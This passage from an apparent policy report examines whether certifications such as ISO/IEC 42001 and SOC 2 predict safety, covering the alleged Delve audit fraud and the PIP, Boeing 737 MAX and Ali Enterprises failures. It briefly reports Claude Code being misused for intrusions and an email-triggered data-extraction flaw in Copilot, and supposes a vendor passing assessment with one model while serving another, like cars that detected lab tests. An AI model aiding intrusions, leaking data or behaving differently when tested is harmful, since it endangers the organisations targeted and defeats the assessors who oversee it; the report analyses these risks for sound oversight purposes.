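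### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and incidents

No published study seems to link ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to the number of incidents that companies or their customers experience. Nobody can therefore say from outcome evidence whether certified AI developers are safer than uncertified ones.

An observational study of whether certification predicts safe performance would need the date and scope of each certificate, similar companies without one, independent incident counts from before and after certification, and figures on how much people used each system. Public lists of AI incidents are a poor substitute for independent counts because they depend heavily on news reports, and journalists write more about famous companies, which are also the most likely to be certified.

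The study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of uncertified vendors have a serious incident each year, and certification reduces incidents by 20%, the figure from the American study of workplace safety certificates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 7,000 vendor-years in each group, for example by following 1,000 certified and 1,000 uncertified vendors for seven years. They could finish sooner by counting smaller, more frequent failures, such as wrong answers that customers reported, if vendors agreed to record them the same way.

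Certified companies have had incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic already held its certificate, which covers model development as well as products. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending an email, even if nobody clicked on it. Microsoft fixed the fault and said that no customer had been affected. Its auditors have recorded no nonconformities for Copilot two years in a row.

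The certificate's scope therefore does not explain these incidents, as it would if the certificate had covered a different department. But neither incident shows that certification is useless. In the earlier example, 45 of the 675 tools certified under even the strict check were unsafe, and products with millions of users will have some incidents even when a company manages them well. Anthropic itself found the attack, closed the accounts and told the victims, which is what a working management system should lead a company to do. At the next surveillance visit, an auditor could examine how a company responded to an incident, but a buyer could not learn from the certificate what the auditor found.

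## Case reports: how certified products and firms failed

When a certified product fails badly, investigators can sometimes reconstruct what the assessor checked and what they missed, a level of detail that statistical studies rarely contain. Three well-documented failures involve breast implants, an airliner and a clothing factory. A fourth case, from 2026, is still only alleged, but it comes from the market where AI companies buy their certificates.

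### Delve and the matching audit reports

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies get through security audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Most of its clients wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes a company's security controls, the tests of those controls and the results. Some wanted a certificate for ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security.

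These reports covered information security, not AI safety. An employer could take a clean report as evidence that a hiring vendor protects applicants' records, but not that the vendor's tool ranks applicants fairly.

In March 2026 a former client of Delve, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accused the company of fraud. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that it gave clients made-up evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself for willing audit firms to sign. The main evidence was a spreadsheet with links to clients' reports, which had become public in December. DeepDelver found 494 SOC 2 reports among the files, and 493 of them contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. That widely quoted figure does not show that the 493 reports matched throughout.

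The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver counted 259 reports on how clients' controls worked over about three months. In all 259, the reason given for not testing whether the client deletes departing customers' data was that no customer had left. If each client had only a 5% chance of losing a customer in that time, the chance that none of them did would be about one in 600,000. All 259 were also missing the same verb in a sentence about security incidents. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own systems.

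In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied the allegations. It said that it does not issue reports, and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and write the final reports. It called overlapping wording normal, because clients adopt standard controls and auditors supply the templates. It described the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points for clients to edit.

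Templates can explain matching descriptions of controls. They are a poor explanation for matching test results, and a worse one for results written before the client described its systems. But Delve says the leaked files were drafts, and a draft can't show what an auditor did before signing the final report. The auditors' working papers would show what work they did. DeepDelver is also an unhappy customer who admits to knowingly adopting inaccurate policies.

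In April Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign. How someone obtained the files may matter in court but doesn't explain their wording. Kaushik also apologised to customers and said the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve had halted automation that interacts with audits and was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards. Delve had offered clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which a specialist tries to break into a system. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients nevertheless announced that they were moving to competitors.

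### Who could have noticed, and what the accountants changed

Delve's clients were best placed to notice the problems. DeepDelver describes completing a risk assessment by accepting ten default risks, and publishing a web page that listed security measures the company did not have. A buyer might also have asked how much checking the price could pay for, as with the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat. Delve's offer to DeepDelver's company fell from $15,000 to $6,000, even with an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test included.

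The companies that received the reports had less information, and Corporate Compliance Insights observes that buyers tend to relax once a vendor hands over a SOC 2 report. Some of DeepDelver's large customers never opened theirs. Others learned more from asking for the penetration test report, which did not exist, than from the SOC 2 report, and several of those deals fell through.

Other accountants review the work of American audit firms once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file may miss duplication that would show up when comparing several. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new advice to make such comparisons. If a firm's timetables look unreasonably short, for example, reviewers may pick about five of its engagements and compare the risk assessments, sample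 sizes and tests. If these are identical, the reviewers will probably conclude that the engagements do not conform with professional standards. The AICPA also planned to monitor such reviews more closely from June 2026. The article does not mention Delve.

AICPA has also said that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It can discipline auditors who are its members and refer unlicensed ones to state authorities, but these powers do not cover software companies. Delve is also a defendant in one of several lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, a company that employs gig workers to train AI. According to CorrMag, in an apparent repost of a Business Insider story, the plaintiffs also named Berrie AI, whose compliance with certain standards Delve had certified. Delve denies issuing any certifications. No court or professional body appears to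 have made a public finding on the allegations.

Companies that relied on flawed reports may themselves be held responsible, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The same could happen to an employer that relied on a worthless certificate for its hiring tool.

AI certificates come from much the same market as security certificates. Schellman and other firms that audit AI companies also do security audits, and AICPA, which governs SOC 2, now works with AIUC. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile of another compliance software company, says clients can collect evidence once and reuse it for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Reuse saves work when the evidence is sound, since the same access log can serve each audit, but it also lets one fabrication support several certificates.

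DeepDelver also says that Delve's sales staff boasted that no client had ever failed an audit. If none had, careful and careless clients passed at the same rate, so buyers could learn nothing from a pass.

### PIP breast implants

Between 1997 and 2010, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. It also reviewed the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. The implants carried the CE marking, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received them. PIP had filled most of the implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

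TÜV Rheinland visited the implant manufacturer PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV's auditors. The auditors examined procedures and documents but did not analyse the gel in finished implants. After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French government inspectors went to the factory in March 2010 and discovered the unapproved silicone. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

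Auditors could have exposed the fraud much earlier, without knowing any chemistry, by comparing the manufacturer's gel purchases with its implant sales. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of the approved gel, so invoices for only 8 tonnes would be very hard to explain.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received the implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the medical device law of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But it said that a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law.

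National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. An assessor can do everything the rules generally require without ever examining the material that goes into patients, and whether it is liable for the resulting harm may depend on the country.

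The EU has since adopted a 2017 regulation on medical devices that requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit, at least once every five years, to each manufacturer whose quality system they approve, and to test a sample of devices during the visit. The AI Act is less strict. Its Annex VII requires periodic audits but does not say that any must be unannounced, and it allows but does not require additional tests during them.

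An AI vendor could easily copy PIP's fraud. A large model costs more to run than a small one, so the vendor could give the assessor the large model and serve most customers with the small one. The vendor's quality procedures and test reports would look perfect, but employers would be using a different hiring tool from the one assessed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. It had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees who were supposed to act on the FAA's behalf. Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers understand a new aircraft better than any regulator, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to check every component itself.

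One of the new components was MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

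In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had tested what happens when MCAS activates by mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's simulator tests did not reproduce the sensor failure itself, which also sets off several other cockpit warnings. Like the test pilots, the airline crews had to deal with a nose that kept dropping, but they also faced a confusing set of alarms at the same time.

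Boeing's delegated employees were in the best position to object, but in a November 2016 company survey, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a US House committee's 2020 report on the crashes. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Delegation does not explain everything, since Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

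The aircraft began returning to service in the United States in November 2020, with software that compares readings from two sensors and activates only once per event. A law passed that December tightened the FAA's control over the employees who do delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

For most high-risk AI systems, the EU relies on the developer even more than the FAA did, because under internal control no regulator has to approve the assessment before the sale. MCAS also shows the danger of changing a system after it has been assessed. Its designers later made it about four times as powerful, but the assessment was not updated to match.

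### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard on working conditions that covers child labour, pay, hours, and health and safety. RINA based the certificate on visits by a Pakistani subcontractor.

Workers found exits locked and windows barred. The building also had a wooden mezzanine, which burned, and lacked an effective alarm. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of setting the fire as part of an extortion scheme. The arson does not explain why so many people could not get out, and the health and safety part of the certificate was supposed to cover escape from a fire, however it started.

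An honest auditor could have missed a locked exit, because a manager can unlock a door for the day of a visit. Surviving workers told reporters that managers had coached them on what to tell inspectors. But nobody could have removed the bars or the mezzanine temporarily, so a fire engineer on an ordinary, announced visit should have noticed both. Social auditors, though, need not be engineers and often have to cover a long list of topics in a few days.

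The factory's workers knew about the doors but had little protection if they complained. Its main customer, the German retailer KiK, was in a stronger position because it could have sent its own engineers and taken its orders elsewhere. In 2016, KiK agreed to pay the victims more than $5 million in further compensation. RINA denied responsibility and in 2020 declined to sign a mediated agreement with the victims' representatives.

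Clothing brands and unions drew up an agreement for Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza factory collapse, and it began to cover Pakistan in 2023. Specialist engineers inspect buildings under the agreement, and the results are public. The brands pay for the programme, so inspectors do not depend on factory owners for their next job.

### Four kinds of failure

Each case combines several weaknesses, and each weakness needs a different remedy.

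| Kind of failure | Where it occurred | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence | PIP hid its industrial silicone; Boeing pilots deceived the FAA; Delve's clients allegedly used invented minutes and test results | Evidence from someone other than the assessed firm, such as its suppliers |
| The wrong object examined | TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's procedures but not its gel; the FAA had a safety assessment of an earlier version of MCAS | Examination of the product that customers actually receive |
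| Dependence on the assessed firm | Boeing paid the employees who did the FAA's work; PIP paid its certifier; Delve's audit firms allegedly relied on it for clients and conclusions | Assessors whom someone else chooses and pays |
| No unannounced check | PIP had notice of every visit; managers at Ali Enterprises could prepare workers for inspectors | Surprise visits |

Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. If TÜV Rheinland's auditors had visited PIP unannounced but checked only the quality manual, they would have found it in order. A completely independent certifier would have approved MCAS if it had seen only the description of the weaker version.

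A scheme based on tests would have had the best chance of catching PIP. Some of the implants contained the approved gel, so the result would have depended on how the sample was chosen. If three-quarters contained industrial silicone, a laboratory that analysed three implants picked at random from hospitals' stocks would have had a 98% chance of finding it in at least one. If PIP had chosen the three, the chance would have been close to zero.

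Better tests than the ones Boeing ran could also have caught the fault in MCAS. A useful test would have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, failed the sensor without telling them and left all the alarms on. An equivalent test for an AI agent would combine several problems, such as a hostile document and a tool that returns bad data, because an agent may cope with each problem separately but fail when they occur together.

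At Ali Enterprises, a tester could have set off the alarm and timed an evacuation. Any such drill would have exposed the barred windows and the poor alarm, but only an unannounced one would have exposed the locked doors.

The Delve case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that tests solve the problem, because SOC 2 already requires auditors to test controls. If the allegations are true, the reports described tests that nobody had properly carried out. A genuine penetration test could have found security holes however good the paperwork looked, but an assessor who is willing to invent an audit can also invent a penetration test. An AI certificate based on tests has the same weakness unless a second assessor can repeat some of them. Even an honest tester can get a false result, as happened with Volkswagen's cars, which detected when they were being tested in a laboratory.

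### Why scandals cannot show how often certificates fail

All four cases are well known because something went wrong, or allegedly did. To calculate how often certificates fail, a researcher would also need to count the certified products that caused no trouble.

Suppose one certifier approved 10,000 products and 10 turned out to be dangerous, while another approved 100 and 5 turned out to be dangerous. Journalists could write twice as many articles about the first certifier's failures, although the second certifier's failure rate is 50 times as high.

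The cases also can't show which kind of certificate fails more often. Three of the four largely involved process evidence, but process certificates are common. If nine in ten certificates were based on process evidence and every kind failed equally often, about nine in ten scandals would involve process certificates.

News coverage is a biased record of how often certification fails. A disaster at a certified factory makes a better story than one at an uncertified factory, which makes certificates look less reliable than they are. But coverage also misses failures that nobody notices, which makes certificates look more reliable. The public learned about PIP because its implants ruptured and surgeons noticed. If a certified hiring tool rejected older applicants slightly too often, the public might never find out.

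Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Many honest manufacturers had as much notice of their audits as PIP did, and many factories with barred windows have never burned. To find out how well a warning sign predicts failure, researchers would have to look for it both in certified firms that failed and in those that did not.
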